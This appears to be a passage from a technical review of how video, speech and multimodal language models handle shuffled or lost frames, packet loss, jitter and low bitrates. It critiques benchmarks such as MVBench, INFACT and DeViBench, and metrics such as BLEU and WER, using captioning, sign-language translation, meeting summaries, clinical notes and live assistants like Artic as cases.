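Rearranging the frames reduced I3D's accuracy on Kinetics by 4%, while adding noise to the pixels reduced it by 39%. Rearrangement also reduced accuracy only slightly on UCF101 and HMDB51, but I3D lost half its accuracy on Something-Something. That dataset includes pairs of actions that turn into each other when reversed, such as folding and unfolding something, or pulling something from left to right and from right to left.

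Part of the large drop may come from the scoring rather than from model errors. Reversed clips appear to keep their original labels, so a model that correctly recognises unfolding in a reversed folding clip is marked wrong. The averages do not separate these cases from mistakes caused by frozen or skipped frames.

Schiappa and colleagues interpret the higher score of TimeSformer, a transformer, as a sign that transformers cope better with disturbed timing. The score may also be higher because TimeSformer relied less on movement to begin with. Its accuracy on clean Something-Something clips, calculated from the published scores, was lower than I3D's or SlowFast's.

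### The 2025 trustworthiness benchmark

In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 23 video language models, which take video frames and text and answer in text. They used 200 videos from MVBench, a multiple-choice test. They sampled frames evenly from each video and dropped or shuffled frames with a probability of 0.2. They then subtracted the models' accuracy on the disturbed videos from their accuracy on the intact ones.

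The paper's table of scores does not support the contrast in its written summary, which reports a drop of 0.0 points for Gemini 1.5 and describes the Claude models as notably sensitive to missing or misplaced frames.

| Model | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Oryx-34B | −3.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −2.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.0 |
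| GPT-4o | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 4.2 |

A negative number means the model did better on the disturbed videos. Claude 4 Sonnet lost slightly less than Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Oryx-34B, which struggled according to the summary, did best of all 23. These differences are probably mostly due to chance. If the disturbance changed whether one answer in ten was right, the margin of error on 200 questions would be about four points either way, and nearly every result in the table falls within that range. It is also unclear whether the probability of 0.2 applied to each frame or to each video. If it applied to each video, about four fifths of the videos stayed intact.

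The choice of test made a small effect likely. In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) completely shuffled the frames of MVBench videos and gave them to two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model. The smaller version kept 99% of its accuracy and the larger one 96%. On TVBench and TempCompass, two tests that focus on timing, both versions kept 83% to 86%. If a complete shuffle hardly matters on MVBench, a partial one can't show much about how well a model handles frames in the wrong order.

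A weak model can also look stable because its accuracy is already too low to fall much. Video-ChatGPT lost only 0.2 points and ranked fifth for stability, but in another part of the same benchmark it correctly answered just 1% of questions about intact MVBench videos. Wang and colleagues found that, across the 23 models, those more stable when frames were missing or misplaced tended to be worse at understanding videos.

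### Questions whose answer should change

INFACT takes the opposite approach to scoring. Yang and colleagues selected questions that depend on order, shuffled or reversed the frames, and counted a changed answer as a success:

Temporal sensitivity = correct answers abandoned after the change ÷ correct answers on the intact video.

Some questions were about what the video shows, such as which way a wheel turns. Others required outside knowledge, such as whether the steps for replacing a laptop screen are in a logical order. Each of the 14 models received 16 frames per video. The table gives the average for shuffling and reversal.

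| Model | Questions about the video | Questions needing outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| PLLaVA-13B | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model on intact videos and the most sensitive to frame order, but it still gave nearly half of its correct answers about the video after the evidence for them was gone. Eight of the twelve open models scored zero on the knowledge questions, meaning they never changed a correct answer.

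Those zeros may come from models that say "yes, the sequence is correct" every time. The questions about steps have only two answers, so such a model will be right on some intact videos and will never change its answer. The scoring would also penalize a perfect model unless Yang and colleagues left the illogical sequences out of the order test. They made these sequences by shuffling the steps of real instructional videos, and shuffling such a video again will usually leave it illogical, so a perfect model would keep its answer and lose marks.

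A model might also change its answer simply because the altered video confuses it. To check this, Yang and colleagues shuffled and reversed videos for questions that do not depend on order. Qwen3-VL-8B changed 9% of its correct answers on these questions, compared with 28% on the order-dependent ones. The other models in this comparison showed a similar gap, so the score measures some use of order, along with some confusion.

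### Robust, or blind to time?

The clearest evidence that models can miss a change in the order of events comes from an experiment with instructional videos. Ahn and colleagues asked three leading models of 2024 to put three to six events in the order in which they appeared. One video showed someone arranging stones in a circle, lighting pine needles and looking at the ashes. When the researchers swapped the first and last events, GPT-4o still gave the usual order for making a campfire. On one of the two video collections, its share of fully correct answers fell from 40.8% to 2.1% when events were out of their usual order. Across all three models, between 78% and 93% of the answers that went from right to wrong repeated the order given before the change.

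But the same models could often tell the order of events without a familiar story to rely on. Ahn and colleagues also joined unrelated clips, such as someone eating spaghetti and then someone swimming. GPT-4o listed four such events in the correct order 80% of the time, compared with 85% for people. With eight events, GPT-4o fell to 52% and people to 80%. GPT-4o could evidently detect the order of a few events, but its expectations about campfires outweighed what the video showed.

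Models may also fail to use frame order that would help them. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling the frames barely affected several vision language models. On one dataset, Qwen3-VL's score went from 0.551 to 0.554. Specialised video models without a language component did much worse on the shuffled clips, which suggests that the order of expressions carries useful information. They may also have done worse because they had not been trained on shuffled faces.

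In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B answered 37.1% of 105 questions about simulated collisions correctly with the frames in order, 40.0% with them shuffled and 17.1% with no frames. The model clearly used the frames but showed no sign of benefiting from their order. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Shuffling could also have made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right without changing the total much.

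On TVBench, however, Luan and colleagues found that the same model scored 53.9% with frames in order, 41.2% with them shuffled and 31.9% with them reversed. The newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 56.1%, 37.6% and 28.9%. A model that ignored frame order would score the same in all three cases. Reversal lowers scores more than shuffling because it gives the model evidence for the opposite answer.

Luan and colleagues also found timing information inside a model that did not affect its answers. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen3.5-9B, and it could tell speeding up from slowing down with 83% accuracy at an early layer. When the model had to choose between those two answers, it was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. In ordinary multiple-choice questions about speed, it seldom chose either one. Shuffling the frames will not change an answer that a model gives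 by default.

Training the model on 4,000 artificial clips whose labels depended on order raised its accuracy on TOMATO, a test of motion understanding, from 32.1% to 54.6% with frames in order and from 23.3% to 25.6% with frames shuffled. Its relative robustness, the shuffled accuracy divided by the ordered accuracy, fell from 0.73 to 0.47. Ranking models by relative robustness would therefore favour the model before this training, even though it was less accurate in both conditions.

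A score that stays stable when frames are shuffled shows real robustness if the answer does not depend on their order. If the answer does depend on order, a stable score usually means that the model was guessing, giving a default answer or relying on what normally happens. Only accuracy on order-dependent questions with the frames intact can show which models could use timing in the first place.

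### Writing while frames arrive

Many models for live video alternate between taking in a frame and writing a few words. *Speak While Watching* (Lin, Tong and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model cannot take in a new frame while it writes. If an obstacle appears in front of a blind user while the model is writing a long sentence, the frame that shows the obstacle has to wait, even if the network works perfectly.

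Lin and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL to alternate between reading a frame and writing exactly three tokens, or pieces of text. During testing, they randomly varied the number of tokens per frame to imitate frames that arrive in bunches and replies that fall behind. The model's video descriptions dropped from 44.1 to 40.6 on BLEURT, an automatic score of how closely a text matches a reference in meaning. Some descriptions contained repeated or broken phrases.

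The likely cause is that each new frame interrupts the sentence the model is writing. In the usual design, pictures and text share one numbered sequence, so a block of picture data separates the next word from the previous one. Lin and colleagues tried three designs that keep the text together and let the model take in frames while it writes. These scored between 50.6 and 51.5 at the regular pace and slightly higher at the random pace.

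This test disturbed the rhythm of writing, but every frame still arrived in the right order. It therefore gives no evidence about lost frames and only indirect evidence about late ones. The alternating model had also trained only at a fixed pace, so training at varied paces might have made it steadier.

### Speech in the wrong order

Order matters at least as much in speech. "Cat" and "tack" have the same three sounds in opposite orders, so a recogniser that ignored order could not tell them apart. Swapping two neighbouring 20-millisecond packets in the middle of a long vowel should do little harm, but moving a 200-millisecond piece could put a syllable in the wrong word. No one seems to have published a test of a current recogniser on deliberately shuffled packets.

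The nearest evidence on reordering may be Kumalija and Nakamoto's finding that variable delay alone raised the word error rate in a set-up with no jitter buffer. If later packets overtook earlier ones, reordering may have caused some of the extra errors.

INFACT also tests subtitles that are out of step with the picture. Yang and colleagues added spelling errors to the subtitles and shifted them by half a second to two seconds. Models kept between 88% and 98% of their correct answers. The video usually contained enough evidence without the subtitles, so the result shows that mistimed text seldom distracts a model, but not that a model can match it to the right moment.

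### What a real connection does

Shuffling a clip's frames does not simulate a network fault well, because receivers normally put packets back in order. If they did not, compressed video would decode into smeared frames rather than clear frames in the wrong order.

Shuffling a clip also moves frames much further in time than a typical network delay does. Luan and colleagues gave models two frames per second, so neighbouring frames were half a second apart. A packet that arrives 40 milliseconds late cannot swap two of these frames, whereas completely shuffling a 30-second clip moves each frame by ten seconds on average. Results from shuffled clips are therefore better evidence of how a model uses frame order than of how it would perform on a bad connection.

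Apps that send separate still pictures could be an exception. If each picture travels on its own QUIC stream, a later one can arrive before an earlier one, so the app has to sort them by timestamp. Gemini's video chat, which sends about one picture a second over QUIC, could in principle work this way.

Frozen and missing frames are much more common than frames in the wrong order, but the main tests do not isolate their effects well. In their summary scores, Schiappa and colleagues averaged the results for frozen frames with those for shuffling and reversal. Wang and colleagues gave dropped and shuffled frames a single combined score. A more realistic test would remove consecutive frames, repeat the last frame during the gap and score the result separately.

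## What happens to captions, translations and summaries?

A caption written from a smeared video usually reads like any other caption. Models that generate text choose each word partly from the words before it, so the grammar stays correct even when the input contains little usable information. Damage affects the facts more than the grammar, and can lead the model to omit, change or invent them. Readers who did not see the video or hear the call are unlikely to notice these errors.

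Researchers have tested captions under simulated packet loss. The evidence on translations and summaries comes almost entirely from other kinds of damage.

### Captions over a bad link

Chang and Fu ran a captioning model called UniVL on MSR-VTT, a collection of short videos with 20 human captions each. They scored the output with BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which measure how much a caption's wording overlaps with the human captions. On their worst link, BLEU-4 fell from 41.5 to 37.6, ROUGE-L from 60.9 to 57.8 and METEOR from 29.0 to 26.3. The captioning model kept 91% of its BLEU-4 score on this link, while the action recognition models kept less than half of their accuracy on Kinetics.

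Yet 74.4% of the captions changed. That figure needs its control, because 48.6% of captions changed even without network corruption. Re-encoding the video could cause such changes, as could randomness in the choice of words. Without corruption, then, 51.4% of captions stayed the same, and on the worst link 25.6% did. If the captions that changed in the control would also have changed on the bad link, the network altered about half of the rest:

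(51.4 − 25.6) ÷ 51.4 ≈ 0.50.

A changed caption can still be correct, so neither percentage is an error rate. The paper's examples include both harmless and harmful changes. For one video, "a man is talking about a small egg" became "a man is talking about something", which is true but omits the only specific fact. The same video, sent over a fast wired link that caused hardly any visible damage, produced "a man is talking about a product", so the model didn't reliably identify the egg even with little damage. In another example, a man "standing on the stairs and talking" became a man with a cap "walking on the floor", which changes both the place and the action.

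The loss of detail had little effect on the scores partly because Chang and Fu compared each generated caption with all 20 human captions and kept the highest score. Some people describe a video in general terms, so a vague caption has a good chance of matching someone's wording. As in their other tests, the scores also cover only videos that still opened after streaming.

### Why overlap scores miss changed facts

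BLEU-4 counts how many of a text's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences also occur in a reference text. If p₁ to p₄ are those four shares, then

BLEU-4 = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼,

where the penalty lowers the score of texts shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the only reference is "a man is standing on the stairs and talking", and a model writes "floor" instead of "stairs". Eight of nine words match, six of eight pairs, four of seven triples and three of six four-word sequences. The score is

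(8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 3/6)^¼ ≈ 0.66, or 66 out of 100.

The correct caption "a man stands talking on the stairs" scores zero because none of its four-word sequences occurs in the reference. Extra references and averaging over thousands of captions reduce such extremes, but the score still doesn't account for which words matter. Confusing "stairs" with "floor" counts the same as any other mismatch, and omitting "not" lowers the score no more than omitting "the".

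### Sign language translation

*Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026) shows how an overlap score and a test of facts can disagree about the same damaged sign language video. The researchers tested six systems that translate signing into written German or Chinese. The German videos are weather forecasts, and the Chinese ones cover daily life. The researchers hid the signers' hands or faces, shuffled the frames, or replaced the visual data with random noise.

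Besides BLEU-4, they used a question-answering score. A language model writes multiple-choice questions from the human translation, about details such as time, quantity and negation. It then tries to answer them from the system's translation alone, with "not stated" as one option. The score is the share of correct answers.

With the faces hidden, the systems kept 63% to 86% of their BLEU-4 score on the Chinese videos but only 40% to 68% of their question-answering score. Much of the usual wording remained even where the facts were lost. On the German forecasts, they kept 53% to 68% of their BLEU-4 score and 62% to 70% of their question-answering score, so some translations probably changed their wording but kept the information. A drop in BLEU-4 can therefore be smaller or larger than the loss of facts.

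The noise test shows which words a system can produce without seeing anything. The systems still produced 69% as many correct function words in German as they did on undamaged video, and 78% as many in Chinese. Function words, such as "the" and "in", are easy to predict from the rest of a sentence. For content words, such as nouns and verbs, the figure was only 7% to 16%. Function words contributed about 37% of the BLEU-4 score on undamaged video, whereas at least 95% of the question-answering score depended on content.

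The question-answering score has weaknesses too. On the German forecasts, systems given only noise still kept 8% to 15% of their score, presumably because some facts about the weather are easy to guess. The score can also stay too high when a single fact is reversed. Ranum and colleagues tested both scores on PAWS-X, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. A true paraphrase outscored a pair with a changed meaning 83% of the time under question answering and 61% under BLEU-4, where chance would give 50%. But English pairs with a changed meaning still scored 55.7% on question answering, because most of the facts in each sentence stayed the same.

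None of this damage came from a network, and a mask that hides both hands in every frame removes far more than a smear that crosses one hand for half a second. The study is therefore better evidence about the scores than about how well sign language translation would work under packet loss.

### Descriptions that go round in circles

Damaged input might also make a video model repeat itself, as Whisper does when it receives little sound. In *VIDEOSTF*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had ten video language models describe videos from a set of 10,000. They counted a description as repetitive if any sequence of five tokens occurred in it more than once. This threshold is low, since using a phrase like "on the right side of" twice is enough to meet it. Even on undisturbed videos, the share of repetitive descriptions ranged from 3% to 91%, depending on the model and the number of frames.

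The researchers then added, deleted or replaced one or two frames, or reversed or shuffled all of them. Qwen3-VL-8B repeated itself on 8% to 13% of undisturbed videos, and these changes roughly doubled that rate on average. But adding or deleting frames also changes how many frames the model receives, which can itself affect repetition. As a control, Cao and colleagues sampled the same number of frames evenly from the original video. The table gives the share of repetitive descriptions for two versions of LLaVA-Video-7B, one trained only on video.

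| Frames given to the model | Standard version | Video-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Original 32 | 8% | 61% |
| 34, after adding two | 18% | 55% |
| 34, evenly sampled | 10% | 49% |
| 30, after deleting two | 10% | 57% |
| 30, evenly sampled | 14% | 61% |

Adding two frames produced more repetition than the matching control in both versions, while deleting two produced less. Of these changes, deletion most resembles frame loss, and comparison with the control provides no evidence that the gaps themselves cause repetition.

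The other controls also give little reason to expect ordinary packet loss to cause much repetition. When Cao and colleagues replaced two of the 32 frames with frames from a different video, the standard version's repetition rate rose from 8% to 17%, but a network does not normally insert frames from another video. Blur, noise, heavy JPEG compression or a covered patch on the same two frames raised the rate by at most two percentage points. A frozen picture also seems unlikely to start a loop. Five models repeated themselves on 0% to 30% of videos when given 16 copies of one frame, compared with 7% to 85% when given 16 real frames. Smears that spread over many frames have not yet been tested.

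When a model repeats itself, the extra text adds almost no information. In one example, a model described two puppies as "in the corner, facing each other" five times. Descriptions with more than four copies of a phrase averaged 382 words, against 145 for those without repetition, but contained slightly fewer distinct content words. Multiple-choice tests don't detect this fault. The standard version correctly answered 83.6% of questions about videos it had described repetitively and 86.6% of questions about the others. For the video-only version, the two figures were almost equal.

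### From a gap in the sound to a summary

To summarise a call, a speech recogniser usually transcribes the audio and a language model then condenses the transcript. Suppose a manager says, "We can't ship before the fourteenth, and Priya has to approve the budget first." The invented examples below show how a gap in the audio might affect the summary.

| What the network loses | Transcript | Possible summary | Fault |
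|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms at the end of "can't" | "We can ship before the fourteenth, and Priya has to approve the budget first." | The team can ship before the 14th once Priya approves the budget. | Altered |
| 600 ms covering "Priya has to" | "We can't ship before the fourteenth, and approve the budget first." | Shipping will wait until the 14th, after budget approval. | Omitted |
| 20 seconds of the discussion that follows | "Thank you." | The manager thanked the team. | Invented, with the discussion omitted |

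The transcript in the second row has a clumsy join that might make a careful reader suspicious. The language model removes that clue when it turns the broken sentence into a smooth one for the summary. Unless the recogniser marks the gap, the language model cannot determine how much sound is missing.

Summarizing a transcript can also hide or magnify an error. A ten-minute call at 150 words a minute contains about 1,500 words, so a 200-word summary drops many transcription errors along with the small talk. But if a wrong date reaches the summary, it may be one of only a dozen facts there, and the reader no longer has the surrounding conversation that could reveal the mistake.

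Some models summarise audio directly, without a transcript. In principle they could detect a gap and mention it, but current audio models are poor at judging damage. On one task in *MRMAD*, whose simulated faults include packet loss, the best open model scored 33.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Transcription errors in meetings and calls

Most of the evidence about summaries comes from experiments on transcription errors. *Summarizing Speech*, a 2025 survey, reports that these errors make summaries less informative and less coherent. How much harm a study finds depends largely on whether it scores the summary as a whole or checks individual facts.

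In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) scored whole summaries of meetings. They turned 35 meeting transcripts into synthetic speech, added echo and office noise at rising levels, and transcribed the audio with a small version of Whisper. Four language models wrote the summaries, and GPT-4o-mini compared them in pairs. Summary quality typically fell significantly once the word error rate (WER) reached about 20%, although the threshold ranged from 7% to 30%. In the French test from *Enhanced ASR Robustness to Packet Loss with a Front-End Adaptation Network*, Whisper large-v2 exceeded a WER of 20% only when more than 30% of the sound was missing.

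Meeting summaries may be less safe on most connections than they look in that comparison, because the threshold partly depends on the size of the test. With more meetings, a smaller drop would have been statistically significant. The judge also rated overall quality, so a well-written summary with one wrong date could beat a clumsy one with the right date.

For three of the four language models, correcting the names of people, places and organisations improved the summaries most relative to the amount of correction. Correcting only the verbs or adverbs generally helped less. A recogniser can also seldom recover names from context after a gap.

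*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two recognition challenges, reports that scores for summaries of office meetings fell appreciably only with extremely severe errors, such as words deleted at random. Random deletion roughly simulates gaps, but it leaves most sentences partly readable, whereas a long burst of packet loss can remove a whole sentence.

Checking the facts gives a less reassuring result. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, used telephone calls in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the calls, a second model translated them into English, and GPT-4o wrote 200-word summaries. The researchers extracted the most important facts from accurate English versions of the calls and measured two things:

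- Coverage is the share of those facts that appear in the summary.
- Faithfulness is the share of the summary's own statements that the call supports.

Transcription and translation errors together nearly halved coverage, but faithfulness stayed above 90%. GPT-4o wrote more generic summaries, much as the captioning model had replaced an egg with "something". Generic statements are easy to support, so leaving out details barely lowers faithfulness.

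The summaries may also contain altered facts despite their high faithfulness score. In a separate test on whole conversations, the automatic checker accepted about 60% of the statements that human annotators had labelled unsupported, using the same threshold as for the summaries. Many of the wrongly accepted statements had the wrong tense or confused the speakers. Sung and colleagues also found mistakes in the human labels, so the checker's true error rate may be lower. Still, the main finding is more reliable for omissions than for alterations.

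### Small errors in clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on 272 simulated consultations, using Whisper large-v3 to transcribe them and a large Qwen3 model to write the notes. They changed only the background noise. Steady noise raised the word error rate (WER) by 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes from 13.6% on the clean recordings. GPT-5.2 judged safety by comparing each note with a list of facts that doctors had checked.

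Their examples show how a few words can change a note:

| Patient's words | Transcript with noise | Effect on the note |
|---|---|---|
| Can climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless | "three or four steps" | A mild limit becomes a severe one |
| Intense pain for the last two hours | "the last two days" | The problem seems less urgent |
| Does not see a larger circular rash | The word "don't" is missing | The note records a symptom that the patient denied |
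| A dull ache in the right ankle | An added question about blood in the stool and a statement about taking metformin | The note can include an invented symptom or medicine |

The first three rows are alterations. In the third, the transcript omits one short word, which reverses a fact in the note, so you can't work out how many facts the summary omits by counting omitted words. The system's ratings of how urgently patients needed care stayed fairly stable in steady noise, even as more notes became unsafe. A clinic that monitored only those ratings could miss much of the harm.

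*WER is Unaware* (2025) grades transcript errors by their clinical effect instead of counting incorrect words. Its most serious class includes "no chest pain" becoming "chest pain", which counts as only one error in the word error rate (WER). Omitting a patient's confirmation that the doctor answered their questions may count as several errors, but it belongs in a milder class.

Doctors could correct a note before signing it, but *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) warns that errors are easy to miss under time pressure. It also describes how software can get every word right but attribute a patient's words to the doctor, which can turn a complaint into a clinical finding. A gap in the audio when the speaker changes might cause the same mistake, although the paper does not test this.

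### How much of this applies to packet loss?

No published experiment seems to have measured how many facts a summary omits, alters or invents when packets are dropped from a meeting, call or consultation. The captioning test is the only direct measurement here of how packet loss affects longer generated text, and its captions are only one sentence long.

Tests that use short spoken questions are a poor substitute for tests of captions, translations and summaries. Li and colleagues simulated packet loss in spoken Chinese questions and found that, for most of the models, the share of correct answers fell by less than ten percentage points as loss rose from 10% to 50%. But a model that recognises the topic of a general-knowledge question can answer it from what it learned in training, whereas a model summarising a meeting can get the manager's decisions only from the audio.

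Noise and packet loss probably also produce different mixes of errors. Background voices can add words to a transcript, and often did in the clinical test. Lost packets remove sound, so they should cause more missing words and fewer invented ones, except during long dropouts that a recogniser fills with stock phrases.

Burst length probably matters even more for summaries than for transcripts. At 5% loss, a ten-minute call loses 30 seconds of sound. If those seconds are consecutive, they may contain the only mention of a decision.

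## How do live AI assistants cope with a poor connection?

A live assistant has to answer while the connection is still bad, and users notice delays as well as wrong answers. Commercial assistants tested in 2025 coped poorly. When bandwidth ran short, most failed instead of sending a lower-quality stream, and three of six voice apps had no backup when their server became unreachable. Laboratory work suggests that many answers can stay correct at a low bitrate if the sender can identify which part of the picture matters. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often lost packets make a commercial assistant give a wrong answer.

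### When a model takes the call

In a call between people, engineers try to keep the picture sharp and the movement smooth. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chat with AI* that an assistant needs neither, as long as the model answers correctly and quickly. In one of their examples, when they cut the video from 4,000 to 200 kilobits per second, a model could still give the score of a game but could no longer identify the logo on a player's shirt.

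A video assistant also sends far more data than it receives. Xu and colleagues measured up to about 2,000 kilobits per second going up to the server and less than 100 coming down. Mobile networks, however, have more capacity for downloads than uploads. *Artic* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites 5G measurements in which download capacity was 4.8 to 6.5 times upload capacity. The upload link is therefore usually the bottleneck.

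Resending lost packets takes time that a fast assistant may not have. Wu and colleagues set a target of 300 milliseconds for a natural reply. The model takes at least 232 milliseconds even when its only input is sound, which leaves at most 68 for the network. If packets take 30 milliseconds each way, a packet that needs one resend arrives at least 90 milliseconds after it was first sent, too late to meet the target.

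No app came close to that target in 2025. In tests by Xu and colleagues, average waits ranged from about 2.5 seconds for Yuanbao to 4 seconds for ChatGPT, so a 60-millisecond resend would have added about 2%. Server load mattered much more. Doubao took 1.41 seconds longer to answer the same question at 3 p.m. than at 3 a.m. In the later version of their study, which covers six apps and adds an online platform for user ratings, Xu and colleagues conclude that network delay matters less than in a video call between people, and that the assistant's abilities matter most. The 68-millisecond budget applies to an assistant that converses at human speed, and resending will become a serious problem only as models approach that speed.

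### Coarse pictures and missing packets

Low bitrate and packet loss are different faults, but lowering the bitrate can reduce the delay that packet loss causes. Wu and colleagues sent more than 11 hours of video over an emulated 10-megabit link and measured how long frames took to arrive complete. Delays were very long when the bitrate exceeded the link's capacity. Below capacity, delay still rose with the bitrate, because larger frames need more packets and are more likely to lose one.

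Sending video at a lower bitrate makes the picture coarser but reduces resends, because smaller frames are less likely to lose a packet. At 30 frames per second and 4,000 kilobits per second, a frame needs about 12 packets of 1,400 bytes. At 400 kilobits per second, it needs two. With 1% independent packet loss, about 11% of the larger frames lose at least one packet, compared with 2% of the smaller ones. The lower bitrate is worthwhile when the user's question doesn't depend on fine detail.

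### Does uneven arrival matter to a model?

A video call between people needs a jitter buffer because jitter, the variation in frames' arrival times, would otherwise make movement stutter. In *Chat with AI*, Wu and colleagues claim that jitter has no impact on a model. Video models give each frame a position in time, and if the software works out that position from the moment of capture, a frame that arrives 80 milliseconds late still takes its proper place. They conclude that an assistant can do without the buffer and avoid the delay it adds.

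This argument is based on how models work, not on an experiment, and it covers only frames that arrive in time. A correct timestamp doesn't help if the frame showing a traffic light turning red arrives after the model has begun to answer. The decoder also needs compressed frames in order, so the receiver still has to hold back packets that arrive early.

The claim is even weaker for sound. Kumalija and Nakamoto tested a speech recogniser without a jitter buffer, and it made more errors when delay varied, even when no packets were lost. Timing matters most for a full-duplex assistant, which listens while it speaks. Agora's *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) points out that such a system treats a pause as information, so it can mistake network delay for hesitation.

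### Earlier frames in place of lost ones

The first version of *Chat with AI*, from July 2025, also proposed a way to avoid resending video. A phone typically sends about 30 frames per second, but the models the paper cites process at most two. If the frame due for sampling is incomplete, the receiver can discard it and give the model the previous frame.

Let p be the packet loss rate, n the number of packets per frame, and K the number of frames sent for each one the model needs. The chance that a frame arrives complete is

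F = (1 − p)ⁿ,

and the chance that at least one of the K frames does is

S = 1 − (1 − F)ᴷ.

The table gives S for a model that takes two frames per second, with ten packets per frame.

| Frames sent per second | 1% loss | 10% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.4% | 34.9% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 57.6% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 88.3% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

At 1% loss, doubling the frame rate from two to four removes 90% of the failures. But the formula assumes that losses are independent, and a half-second burst of losses can remove every candidate frame.

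The formula also omits error propagation, which left only 30% of frames undamaged in the earlier example with ten packets per frame and 1% loss. The scheme therefore needs either frequent keyframes or frames that do not depend on one another, and both options use more data.

A substitute frame can also be almost half a second old, which hardly matters when someone is reading a label but could matter a great deal when they are crossing a road. The version of the paper published in November 2025 omits this scheme.

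### An assistant in an elevator

*Artic*, the follow-up by the same group at Peking University, begins by measuring a connection in ordinary mobile use. Wu and colleagues took an iPhone 17 into an elevator at 2:45 a.m., when few other people were using the commercial 5G network. The phone sent test data at 5 megabits per second while a server recorded how much arrived. As the user entered the elevator, the rate fell to 1.23 megabits per second within 1.5 seconds.

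They then replayed this change in bandwidth to a prototype assistant that sent video to Google's Gemini Live. The prototype's congestion control, software that estimates how much the network can carry and adjusts the bitrate to fit, took about 1.17 seconds to react. Until then the phone sent more than the link could carry, so a queue formed and the delay reached 1,389 milliseconds. At 1.23 megabits per second, that delay corresponds to roughly 210 kilobytes of queued video.

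After the software cut the bitrate, the picture blurred and the model gave wrong answers. The user in the example was restocking shelves and wanted the assistant to check the products. Wu and colleagues gave the same blurred frames to Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, and it made the same errors. The frames had probably lost detail that any model would need, although the evidence is a few answers from two models by the same company.

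In the same example, the answers were already correct at 968 kilobits per second, and a higher bitrate didn't improve them. This threshold doesn't apply generally, since ordinary encoding needed more than 3,171 kilobits per second to reach 90% accuracy on the group's own benchmark of detailed questions.

The bitrate a model needs depends on the scene and on the information the model already has. A lawn under a blue sky is still recognisable when blurred, but small print is not. A model with visual memory may retrieve the label on a medicine bottle from clear video it received some minutes earlier. Wu and colleagues also suggest that a model could identify a footballer by shirt colour and number when the face is unrecognisable. Such inferences would keep many answers correct, but this one would be wrong if someone else were wearing the shirt.

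The elevator test is about bandwidth, and Wu and colleagues did not set a packet loss rate. The replay also has the weakness that Wan and colleagues found in recorded mobile traces: the network may respond differently to a steady 5-megabit stream than to an assistant that sends less data.

### How Artic adjusts the stream

Artic consists of a bitrate controller, an encoder that favours the important parts of the picture, and a benchmark for tuning and testing them.

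The controller, ReCapABR, asks the model how confident it is that it can answer from the current video, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let C be that confidence, R the current bitrate and B the congestion control's estimate of the available bandwidth. The controller calculates

δ = (0.8 − C) ÷ 0.8,

new bitrate = R + δ × |δ| × (B − R),

and never goes above B. Suppose the stream runs at 1,000 kilobits per second and the network could carry 5,000. If confidence is 0.4, then δ is 0.5 and the bitrate rises to 2,000. At a confidence of 0.8 it stays where it is, and at 0.9 it drops slightly, to about 940. Ordinary congestion control would keep climbing towards 5,000 in every case.

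The unused bandwidth protects against sudden drops. A stream held at 968 kilobits per second would have fit within the elevator's 1.23 megabits per second without forming a queue. The approach is weakest when the model is confident but wrong, because the controller then leaves the bitrate too low. In the group's tests, confidence generally rose and fell with accuracy.

The encoder, ZeCoStream, takes over when the model is performing poorly and the network can't carry a higher bitrate. The model marks the regions that matter to the conversation, such as the products near the user's hands, and the phone compresses everything else more heavily. Because this information reaches the phone late, the model also predicts where each region will move over the next second and a half. Wu and colleagues measured a delay of 1.20 to 1.52 seconds on the Doubao app between capturing a frame and receiving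 the model's predictions. ZeCoStream is normally off because a blurred background could leave the model unable to answer a later question about it.

### Questions that depend on picture quality

DeViBench exists because common video questions are too easy to show how poor picture quality affects a model's answers. Wu and colleagues compressed the videos of StreamingBench, a standard test for models that follow live video, to 200 kilobits per second. This turned right answers into wrong ones on only 8% of the questions, because most can be answered from the outlines of a scene. In a very poor picture, a model can still tell that a player is covering his mouth, but it can't count the spectators.

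To find harder questions, Wu and colleagues showed a model each original video beside its 200-kilobit version and asked it to write questions about details visible only in the original. A second model answered each question twice, once from each version. They kept the questions it got right from the original and wrong from the compressed video, about a quarter of the total. A third model had to agree with the answer before a question entered the benchmark. People who checked a sample of 100 questions could answer 96 of them and judged 93 of the benchmark's answers correct.

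The 2026 version of DeViBench has 1,968 questions with free-form answers. The 2025 version used multiple choice, so a model could guess correctly even when it could not read the picture. About 82% of the new questions involve reading text, and 92% need only a single frame, so the benchmark mostly tests how well models read small text in compressed video. It barely tests how they handle movement, and it does not test how they handle the smears and missing frames that packet loss causes.

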